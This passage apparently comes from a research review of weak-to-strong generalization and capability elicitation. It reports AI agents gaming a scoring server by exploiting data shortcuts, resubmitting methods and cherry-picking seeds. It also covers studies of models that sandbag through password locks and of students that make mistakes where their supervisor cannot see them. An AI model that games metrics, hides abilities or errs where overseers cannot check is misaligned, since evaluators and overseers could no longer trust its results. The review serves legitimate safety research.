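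Some submissions scored well without using either the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. They exploited accidental patterns in the data or got the answers by other means, and Anthropic disqualified those it detected. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. On maths and code, the shortcuts based on data patterns also worked on the harder test questions, so testing on unfamiliar questions from the same kind of source did not expose them. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences because that dataset was harder to exploit.

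The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, even without outright cheating. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

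Each PGR the server returned also revealed a little about the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such server, so they would have to search for a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on tasks without them. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence of the method's value for oversight than the PGR of 0.97.

### Transfer to mathematics and code

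Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to the other two tasks. They allowed adjustments to settings, such as the learning rate, but did not allow parts of a method to be added or removed. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

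The researchers attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code than on maths. They do not name the method there, but the description fits EM Posterior. The elicitation reading predicts this pattern, since a procedure that relies on the student's prior can only be as good as that prior. This also suggests a practical limit, because a supervisor would most want help on tasks where nobody can check the answers, and on those tasks nobody could easily check the student's prior either.

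### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' "most effective". Jack Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 454*, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* say the same, and The Decoder's headline adds that the results "vanished in production". The study, however, calls the method one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore does not show that the best method fails on a production model, because Anthropic tested a different method.

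Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the student's prior. They had asked the base model to choose between replies by producing a single token, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Suppose the prior is 0.52 instead of 0.90, and a teacher who is right 55% of the time gives a contrary label. The formula then lowers the probability of the student's preferred answer to 0.47, so the corrected target slightly favors the teacher's answer. If most priors are this weak, the method leaves most labels much as they were.

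The researchers suspect that the model had the knowledge but that they failed to elicit it properly. They did not try letting the model reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible, since Internal Coherence Maximization drew useful preference labels from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. But one trial cannot distinguish a badly worded question from a model with little to elicit. Wen and colleagues also caution more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets on which they were developed.

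### Criticism and a follow-up

Anthropic released the code and data, but no outside team appears to have published a replication. Most of the outside criticism concerns the comparison with people. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. The comparison was uneven, since two people tuned existing methods for a week while nine agents spent 800 hours on methods of their own choosing. It shows that a large, cheap search can outdo a small amount of expert tuning, but not whether the agents' ideas were individually better. Clark notes that people also contributed by assigning the agents' starting directions.

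In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class the study among tasks that a program can score automatically, with a "bounded human comparison". They gave newer agents the less well-defined research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents did the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers firmly rejected the results. Two papers are a small sample, and these reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Still, the agents were weak at the judgements that scoring by PGR had made unnecessary in the earlier study, such as deciding what evidence would answer the question.

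In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the April study as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric. They note that people must still judge whether the agents are gaming the metric and whether the results carry over to other settings. For weak-to-strong training, that includes judging whether a high PGR reflects the supervisor's intent.

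A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed some weaknesses in the evaluation. It replaced PGR with benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, the agents optimised several benchmarks at once while the researchers kept another hidden. In all ten cases, the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the April study's advice to search over several datasets and is a reason to discount a score based on chat preferences alone.

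Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, whose ideas scored lower on all seven failures they worked on. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the forum post's objection also applies to this comparison. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

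The methods in this study used no weak teacher, but they are relevant to elicitation. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour, and about three quarters of the methods trained the target model on text it had generated itself. The model must therefore have already been capable of much of the better behaviour.

The follow-up included a more successful trial on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote and selected training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by one general index. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, raised the checkpoint's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-related training, so the new examples may have strengthened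 behaviour it had begun to learn. Sonnet 5 also used the audit to choose between its attempts, so a checkpoint trained on the best dataset would probably score somewhat lower on a new audit.

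## Tests on honesty, reward and other safety-relevant targets

To make AI systems safer, a method would have to draw out judgements that people need but cannot make themselves. Recovering most of the performance gap on science questions or chat preferences is not enough. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues name four such judgements: whether an AI system's behaviour endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a system has followed a user's instructions faithfully, and whether code has security flaws or is unsafe to run.

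If the elicited judgement is reliable enough, developers could use it as a reward model. If it is less reliable, people could still consult it by hand as an "oracle" while they look for something better. The immediate aim is to align the first model that can do alignment research on its own, so that it can work out how to align much more capable ones. Of the 2023 tasks, reward modelling is closest to this use and gave the weakest results.

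The plan depends on six assumptions, which Burns and colleagues list and do not regard as valid by default:

1. Base models are highly capable but have no long-term goals of their own, so they do not deceive the people who train them.
2. The strong model has a concept such as honesty, extends it to hard cases in a way people would endorse, and finds it natural enough for training to draw it out.
3. The elicited concept stays accurate when developers optimise another system against it, or alignment requires only a little optimisation of that kind.
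4. Moderately superhuman models can solve alignment, so weak supervision has to bridge a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute, and no more.
5. Such models exist for long enough to do this before vastly more powerful ones arrive.
6. Developers can make a research model safe enough without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

Experiments on current models reveal little about how quickly AI will advance, but they can test some of the other assumptions if they distinguish two ways oversight can fail. The strong model may be unable to make the judgement, or it may be able to but still give a different answer on cases nobody can check. Burns and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define honesty as reporting what one believes, whether or not the belief is true.

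### Truth and more obvious features

Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which something else competes with correctness. School mathematics data has little such competition, so the intended concept looks easy to elicit there. On the new datasets, they tested label-free methods, including CCS and repeated prompting with the model's own answers, and probes trained on correct labels for easy cases.

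In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers chose one solution at random and gave it a feature unrelated to correctness. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a stated opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

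In the 2023 experiments that put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, training rewarded the student for copying it. In the new test, the character's opinion was unrelated to the right answer and the labels did not favour it, but it still caused errors with most of the methods.

A second dataset contained political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with unrelated labels for accuracy and political stance. Every method tracked stance when the prompt was about stance, but when it was about accuracy, all except one kind of ensemble still tracked stance more closely than accuracy. The results were similar for comments from a news site. The prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, but nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness.

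In these failures the prompt named the concept, unlike in the failed poem task, where Wen and colleagues never told the model that the sun mattered. The model may have failed on the political statements partly because a model of this size may not know whether many of the claims are true. That explanation is hard to accept for sexual explicitness, which a language model can surely recognise. In that case the model probably had the ability, but the methods selected a different one.

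Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence loss used in weak-to-strong fine-tuning, but they note that it resembles the label-free methods in their study. A student trained with it may therefore have the same weakness.

### Rare dangers and disputed questions

An overseer looking for malicious code would mostly see harmless code. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues used safe and malicious sequences of computer commands and varied the proportion of each in the training set. They used ROC AUC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this metric, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

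When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that scores were already low with an even mix of safe and unsafe examples, partly because the methods picked up features such as answer length.

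The best result came from a probe trained only on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, with no commands in its training data. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the larger model represents truth generally enough for a probe to find it using trivially easy labels, which would support the assumption that the right concepts are natural to strong models. However, the same kind of probe was not reliably robust to the competing features in the other tests.

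The mix of cases also matters when a weak model supplies the labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may fail to separate the animal from the background, and its labels will be least reliable for the few animals in unusual places. A strong student separates them better, but it learns from the supervisor's labels.

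Their theory covers linear models on fixed pretrained features. Let η_ℓ be the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data, and η_u their share in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, it may fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as this quantity grows:

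mismatch = (η_u − η_ℓ)²

Suppose 5% of the supervisor's training cases were unusual. If 20% of the student's are unusual, the mismatch, which is the squared difference between the two shares, is 0.0225. If 50% are, it is 0.2025, nine times as large. Adding extra examples of a rare danger to the student's training data could therefore backfire if the supervisor has seen very few. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on image benchmarks support the theory.

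As a remedy, they also propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round of weak supervision. This improved results substantially across ten pairs of models and does not require anyone to identify the unusual cases. But it relies on the student's confidence, so it would probably do little for a student that is confident about the wrong feature.

Confidence can also mislead on questions that have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with opinions typical of American liberals or conservatives. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% means that the scores for opinions varied just as much. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an ROC AUC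 above 0.8, but the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation for every label-free and easy-to-hard method. Repeated prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial. Some methods merely learned to tell the two apart. Still, a model asked whether an action is harmful will often face questions people disagree about. The plan does not require developers to settle such questions, but it would help if the model's scores showed which questions are disputed.

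Combining many probes, or training probes on both label-free and easy labelled data, helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn of "silent" failures, because the methods are most useful where no answer key exists to reveal a mistake. For example, a method meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice could pass every benchmark and then miss the violations.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

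Some desirable properties of a model can only be judged from its behaviour across many cases. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether four such properties pass from a weak supervisor to a strong student. Both were small Pythia models, the supervisor with 14 million parameters and the student with 410 million.

In the fairness test, the models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers compared the rates of "yes" predictions for men and women. One robustness test used text in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English, and another used text altered to cause errors. The privacy test measured how often a model reproduced passages from the Enron company emails it had trained on.

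The researchers ran ordinary weak-to-strong training, then added training for each property to the supervisor alone, and finally to both models. They looked for a steady improvement from supervisor to student to strong ceiling:

| Extra training for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar styles | Altered text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
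| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the most relevant to safety, because there the student could learn the property only from the supervisor's labels. On unfamiliar styles, the supervisor got 72% right and the student 75%. On altered text, the extra training raised the supervisor from 71% to 78%, and the student improved but did not outperform it. The student also became fairer, but no fairer than its supervisor.

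When both models received the extra training, the student did better than its supervisor on fairness and both kinds of robustness. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in the tests on fairness and altered text. But the student learned fairness from a direct penalty on unequal predictions, and researchers can write such a penalty only for a property they already know how to measure. The gain in fairness is therefore not evidence that weak labels can teach a student an aim its supervisor cannot specify.

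Privacy behaved differently throughout. The student reproduced 45% of the test passages after ordinary training, 44% when only the supervisor had privacy training, and 26% when both had it. The privacy-trained supervisor reproduced 14%. Larger models memorise more, and even the strong ceiling was less private than the supervisor. What a model leaks depends on what it has memorised from its own training data, so privacy is not a latent ability that labels can bring out. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a stronger model can be better at the task but worse on a property the labels do not cover.

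### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

A student that behaves well on everything its overseer understands and badly elsewhere would leave the overseer worse off. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in students with two conflicting goals. Weak models from GPT-2 and other families taught stronger models to prefer harmless replies. The stronger models were also trained on a second goal, using either a direct reward for some harmful choices or 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpful replies.

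The second goal made the students get some harmlessness questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The researchers then asked where those new mistakes fell. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. Their "deception score" is:

deception score = (new mistakes on questions the strong model knows and the weak one does not) / (all new mistakes)

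If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are of this kind, the score is 0.30. In the reward-modelling experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. Scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. The pattern was the same when students learned only from the teacher's choices, without its probabilities.

Yang and colleagues count any score above zero as deception, which is too loose a criterion. If mistakes were random, the score would roughly equal the share of questions that only the strong model can answer, so a score of 0.30 is remarkable only if that share is much smaller. They compared the two for one teacher, GPT-2-XL, and found that the score rose faster than the share as students became more capable. They infer from this that stronger students have a stronger tendency to deceive.

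The results can also be explained without assuming that the student has any idea of what its teacher knows. On questions the teacher does not know, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so they do little to counteract the second goal, and the student would make its mistakes there. This explanation also accounts for a result that Yang and colleagues found puzzling, that training only on the teacher's correct and confident labels did not help. Such filtering removes the questions the teacher is unsure about, which leaves no labels to counteract the second goal on those questions.

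Whatever the cause, a supervisor checking the cases it understood would see few signs of a problem. The student did not lack the ability, since a strong model trained on correct labels answered these questions correctly. The scores also rose with the capability gap, which is a concern for a plan that depends on bridging several orders of magnitude. Inserting an intermediate model between teacher and student lowered the scores somewhat, probably because the intermediate model could answer some questions that the teacher could not.

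### Training against an elicited judgement

A judge faces a harder test as a reward model than on any benchmark. Suppose it wrongly gives a high score to one in every 1,000 possible replies. A test on 300 replies will probably miss the flaw, but a training run that generates 10,000 will include about ten such replies and reinforce them, so the model learns to produce more.

Burns and colleagues left to future work the question of whether an elicited judgement can withstand optimization against it. The chat assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels is some evidence that it can, at least under an ordinary amount of reinforcement learning on everyday requests, though the reward model used to grade the assistant may share blind spots with the one used to train it. PGR provides no evidence either way, because it is measured on a fixed set of questions that nobody chose to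 fool the student.

### Models that hide what they can do

If a model had aims of its own, it might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they may release a model with a hidden ability without the right safeguards. Elicitation is useful for safety here, whatever it implies about a supervisor's intent, because it lets evaluators see what the model can do.

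*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself, would make it exhibit it. Asking a model to answer as a professional translator would be reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary would not.

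Researchers created a known gap between what models could do and what they showed by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Even when each subject was locked with a different password, training on one usually unlocked others too. The researchers suggest this may be because the truth in general is more salient to a model than the truth about biology in particular.

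The results were worse when the demonstrations came from a weak model, Llama-7B. The unlocked models outperformed Llama-7B, which Greenblatt and colleagues attribute to weak-to-strong generalization, but they often performed far worse than they could with the password. This measures failed elicitation more cleanly than most weak-to-strong experiments do, because performance with the password proves that the models already had the ability. The shortfall also casts some doubt on real evaluations. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that poor performance after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

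Reinforcement learning is another option when evaluators can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. It often recovered most of the hidden performance on code, but it worked poorly on maths when the locked model imitated a weak model that could solve hardly any problems, because there were then too few correct answers to reward.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and partner organisations, made the test adversarial by splitting into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to find those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two when allowed to fine-tune them.

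Fine-tuning restored performance much better than that score suggests. One correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. For one of them, though, the investigators ran out of time to try this on the relevant task and confirmed the result only after the game. Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the investigators wrongly continued to suspect it. The size of a gain was also a poor guide to how much a model had held back. One underperforming model improved by about 35 points after training, but by only 13 when it received its password.

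Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging, even though this training cannot reliably detect it. Training on a different task was less dependable. It helped with the model that underperformed broadly but hardly at all with the model that underperformed on a single test, so evaluators cannot count on the transfer between subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues observed.

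Both studies used models that other people had trained to follow a fairly simple rule. Neither shows whether ordinary base models conceal anything, and a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might also resist the training meant to reveal it. The demonstrations in the auditing game came from a stronger model that could already do the tasks. If no available person or other model had an ability, evaluators would have only weak demonstrations, which often left much of the hidden performance unrecovered.

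## Use of weak supervision to train more capable models

Researchers have also used weak supervision to improve models at mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, where higher scores have commercial value. These studies test whether weak-to-strong generalization helps with ordinary capabilities as well as oversight. The tasks are also a harder test than yes-or-no questions, because a worked solution has many steps at which a student model could copy its teacher's mistakes.

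### Small models as reasoning teachers

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, had small models write full solutions to maths problems and trained Llama2-70b on those solutions. Plain fine-tuning recovered only 8 to 22% of the performance gap on GSM8K, depending on the teacher. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student taught by Gemma-2b solved 10.0% while its teacher solved 11.6%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −26%.

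The paper's own method puts four of the weak model's solutions in the strong model's prompt and has it answer all the training questions. The strong model is then fine-tuned on solutions to the questions where both models reach the same final answer. With Gemma-2b as the weak model, which solved 25% of GSM8K, the strong model reached 60%, compared with 29% after plain fine-tuning and about 72% after training on correct solutions. But the strong model already solved 56% with just the four weak solutions in its prompt, so fine-tuning added four percentage points to what a prompt could elicit.

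A second stage used the weak teacher's mistakes. The student answered each question ten times, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if it came up at least six times. They then trained the student to prefer solutions that reached that answer over solutions that didn't, with the teacher supplying one solution in each pair. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 8.5 points. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, the gain was 3.6 points, but accuracy fell by 0.2 points when both solutions came from the student. The teacher's solutions therefore contributed something that the student's own did not.

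Prompting alone brought out most of the newer Llama3-70b's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and further training helped little or made performance worse. The researchers moved to a harder benchmark, where the student scored 15.7% and its teacher 11.8%, a difference of about 12 questions out of 313.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, gave models correct supervision on easy problems instead of weak supervision on all of them. Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so they expected a model trained to check easy solutions to remain useful on hard ones. They trained evaluators to score solutions step by step on the three easier levels of MATH, then used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning on all five levels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained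 by reinforcement learning, which had supervision at every level.

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy on the easier levels was 53.8%, compared with 44.1% for a model fine-tuned only on easy solutions. On the two hardest levels, it was 16.0% compared with 14.9%, a difference of about three problems out of 262. Another training algorithm reached the same scores without using the hard questions. The evaluators helped more with hard problems when they were used to choose among many attempted solutions. The example solutions in the best-performing dataset came from ChatGPT, so a stronger model may also account for some of the improvement.

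In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weak teacher could replace reinforcement learning on the strong model. Their teachers were small Qwen2.5 models already trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. One teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 59.0% of MATH problems. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2% before training and 79.0% after fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. Reinforcement learning on the student itself gave 80.2% and took about 25 times as long, though this comparison presumably excludes the teacher's training time.

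The 79.0% result used only solutions with correct final answers, so it required an answer key. Without that filter, the student reached 71.2%. With no filter and a weaker teacher of half a billion parameters, the student fell to 52.0%, well below its starting point. The study's main measure does not reflect this loss. It works like PGR, with the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, and the weakened student still scored 41% because it beat its teacher, which solved 32.2%.

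The student seems to have learned a way of working more than any particular knowledge. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers raised its score to 70.2%, almost as high as training on the unfiltered set. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher also produced a better student than a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not learned to reason at length (71.2% against 67.2%). In one example, the student's solution grew from 307 tokens (word fragments) to 984, and it corrected its teacher's arithmetic. The student could have learned to work step by step from the teacher, but it must have already been able to do the arithmetic correctly.

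### Transferring what a small model learned

Imitating a weaker teacher can do harm once the student is better than the teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US maths competition. Training it to imitate a small teacher that solved 51.3% pulled it down to about 50%. They therefore transfer only the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. For each possible next token, they calculate:

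shift = log P(token, teacher after training) − log P(token, teacher before training)

The student receives a reward for choosing tokens with a positive shift. Suppose that training raised the teacher's probability of taking the right next step from 0.4 to 0.6, and the student already takes it with probability 0.8. Imitation would lower the student's probability towards 0.6. The simplest version of the new method instead multiplies the student's odds by the same factor as the teacher's odds grew, raising the student's probability from 0.8 to 0.9.

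This raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 63.1%. It also raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight processors. Another team had achieved a similar result by running reinforcement learning directly on that model, using 32 processors for at least a week.

Feng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the result. If training maximises a reward while keeping a model close to its starting point, the shift equals that reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each question. The small model is then a way to store and reuse, with little compute, a reward that originally came from checking answers. This differs from the safety problem, in which the overseer cannot check the answers.

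In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add the difference between two weak models' predictions to the student's, then train the student towards the result. Using a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, they raised Qwen3-8B's average on four maths competitions from 17.0% to 51.8%, above the teacher's 48.8%. They also tried two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, using the difference between them as a rough guide to how a more capable model differs from a less capable one. This raised the student's average to 23.0%, although both models were weaker than the student and the method used no correct answers. On programming, the gain was about one point. The student's extended reasoning mode was switched off, so it probably had some ability it wasn't using.

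Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, automatically check the student's answers and use the teacher only to speed up learning. They split each update to the student into a part along the teacher's shift, in either direction, and a part unrelated to it. By default, they scale the first part by up to 1.5 times and leave the second unchanged. The correct answers still determine what the student learns, so a weak teacher does not limit it.

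They compared several methods using 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students, on competition maths, a logic puzzle and a text-manipulation task. The teachers averaged 44%.

| How the student trained | Automatic check of its answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 13% |
| Reward for following the teacher's shift | No | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | 45% |
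| Imitation of the teacher | No | 46% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions | No | 49% |
| Teacher's shift added to the student's predictions | No | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning amplified along the shift | Yes | 61% |

The scores are averages over five points in training, so they reflect both learning speed and the final result. Park and colleagues also ran the two rival shift methods with settings from the original papers, which may not suit these tasks. Still, weak guidance combined with an exact check did much better than either did alone. Their method has nothing to amplify when every attempt at a problem fails, because the check then can't show which attempts were better.

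In *Allspark* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning takes turns with the strong student in writing a single chain of reasoning. This improved accuracy in various settings. Because the student's parameters stay fixed, the gain must come from abilities the student already had or from what the small model writes.

### Whether developers use these methods

Researchers at companies including Microsoft and ByteDance contributed to this work. Their main stated motive is that reinforcement learning costs much less on a small model than on a large one. Yu and colleagues add that frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from. Safety researchers have the same difficulty when human supervisors are less capable than the model, so one technique could serve both groups. The technique is also spreading to other subjects. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies it to reward models for biological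 reasoning.

There is no clear public evidence that any developer relies on weak-to-strong training for a released model, but developers disclose few details of their training, so some may use it. In the production methods that Yu and colleagues describe, the teachers are at least as capable as the students. Qwen3's developers trained smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, and DeepSeek-V4 combines the skills of several specialist models built from the same base model. Anthropic has reported trials on its own models, including the null result on Claude Sonnet 4 and the assistant trained without human labels, but these were research experiments.

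### Rewards that contain little information

Reinforcement learning may work largely by elicitation. Random rewards improved a Qwen maths model much more than they improved Llama or OLMo2 models. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that random and even incorrect rewards could produce substantial gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin flip, a reward only for wrong answers, and a reward for answers that match the model's own most common wrong answer. None favours correct answers, so they are unlikely to teach a model how to solve the problems.

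Researchers disagree about what these rewards bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes their effect to data contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to remembered answers. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

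*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can move the model. With random rewards, updates under this limit mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The experiments used problems from datasets not listed among the Qwen model's training sources, so contamination is a less likely explanation there, though such lists may be incomplete.

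Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how a model's earlier training affects what it can learn from poor rewards. In one experiment, they replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

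In another experiment, training on eight maths problems raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 30 points and that of the larger Llama 3.2 3B by about 11. Llama reached high rewards on the training problems sooner than Qwen, but often through reasoning that did not support its answers, which suggests memorisation. When models were rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer, only Qwen models with extra maths pretraining showed lasting improvement.

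Rahman and colleagues then tried to supply what the Llama model lacked by pretraining it on another 52 billion tokens of maths text and fine-tuning it on about 43,500 problems with explicit, verified reasoning. The model then improved in all three settings: few examples, wrong answers and majority voting. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning mostly failed, even after the extra pretraining. This is good evidence for the elicitation reading, because weak supervision became effective only after the model had learned the relevant skills from better data. The need for that data also limits the commercial value of weak labels.

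### The range of the base model

If reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, a trained model should not solve problems that its base model can never solve. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the trained model on 60%. The trained model looks far better on a single attempt, but the base model has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

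In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that appeared after reinforcement learning. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six common training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, learning from another model's outputs could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

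Experiments by Yang, Ma and Liu show that testing a model on a single attempt can miss many problems it is able to solve. One student trained on Llama2-7b's solutions solved 63% of GSM8K problems with one attempt at each and 86% with ten. The strong ceiling, measured on one attempt, was about 72%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view for training that follows a curriculum. Any such method has to deal with problems the model never solves, because every attempt at them earns the same reward. Rahman and colleagues removed these problems from their training sets, and had to leave their smallest models out of the graph experiments because those models solved none of the problems. A curriculum might help if skills learned on easier problems led to a first success on harder ones.

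Longer training might also help, but Rahman and colleagues found small gains at best. When they trained the Qwen maths model on eight problems, its MATH-500 score rose by at most another 1.5 points after the training reward had levelled off. Eight problems are too few to rule out larger gains from long training on more varied ones.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. A base model that finds a proof once in a million attempts can produce it in principle, but few people could use a model that succeeds so rarely. Training it to find the proof reliably adds a practical capability, even if it introduces no new reasoning. Practical capability is usually more relevant to deciding whether a model is dangerous or commercially useful.

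### Three meanings of "beyond human data"

Training a model "beyond human data" can mean using fewer human labels, making the model more accurate than the people or models that supplied the labels, or making it do better than anything in the training data. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

There is good evidence that models can improve with fewer human labels, including the assistant trained without human labels and the gain that Yu and colleagues got from two ordinary weak models. But most of the reasoning studies still relied on correct answers at some point. The small teachers used by Yuan, Feng, Park and their colleagues had all learned from rewards for correct answers. Such rewards are easy to provide in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution, but much harder to provide for questions such as whether a business plan is sound.

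Students also often become more accurate than their labellers, at least when the labeller is a smaller model. The evidence is weaker for human labellers. In the blog-post experiment described earlier, the model outperformed the annotators with its own labels, not with theirs.

None of these reasoning studies shows weak supervision producing results better than anything in the training data. GSM8K, MATH and AIME consist of problems that people have already solved, so even a perfect score would not show this. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute Demski's claim that the pretraining data sets a ceiling on what weak labels can elicit.

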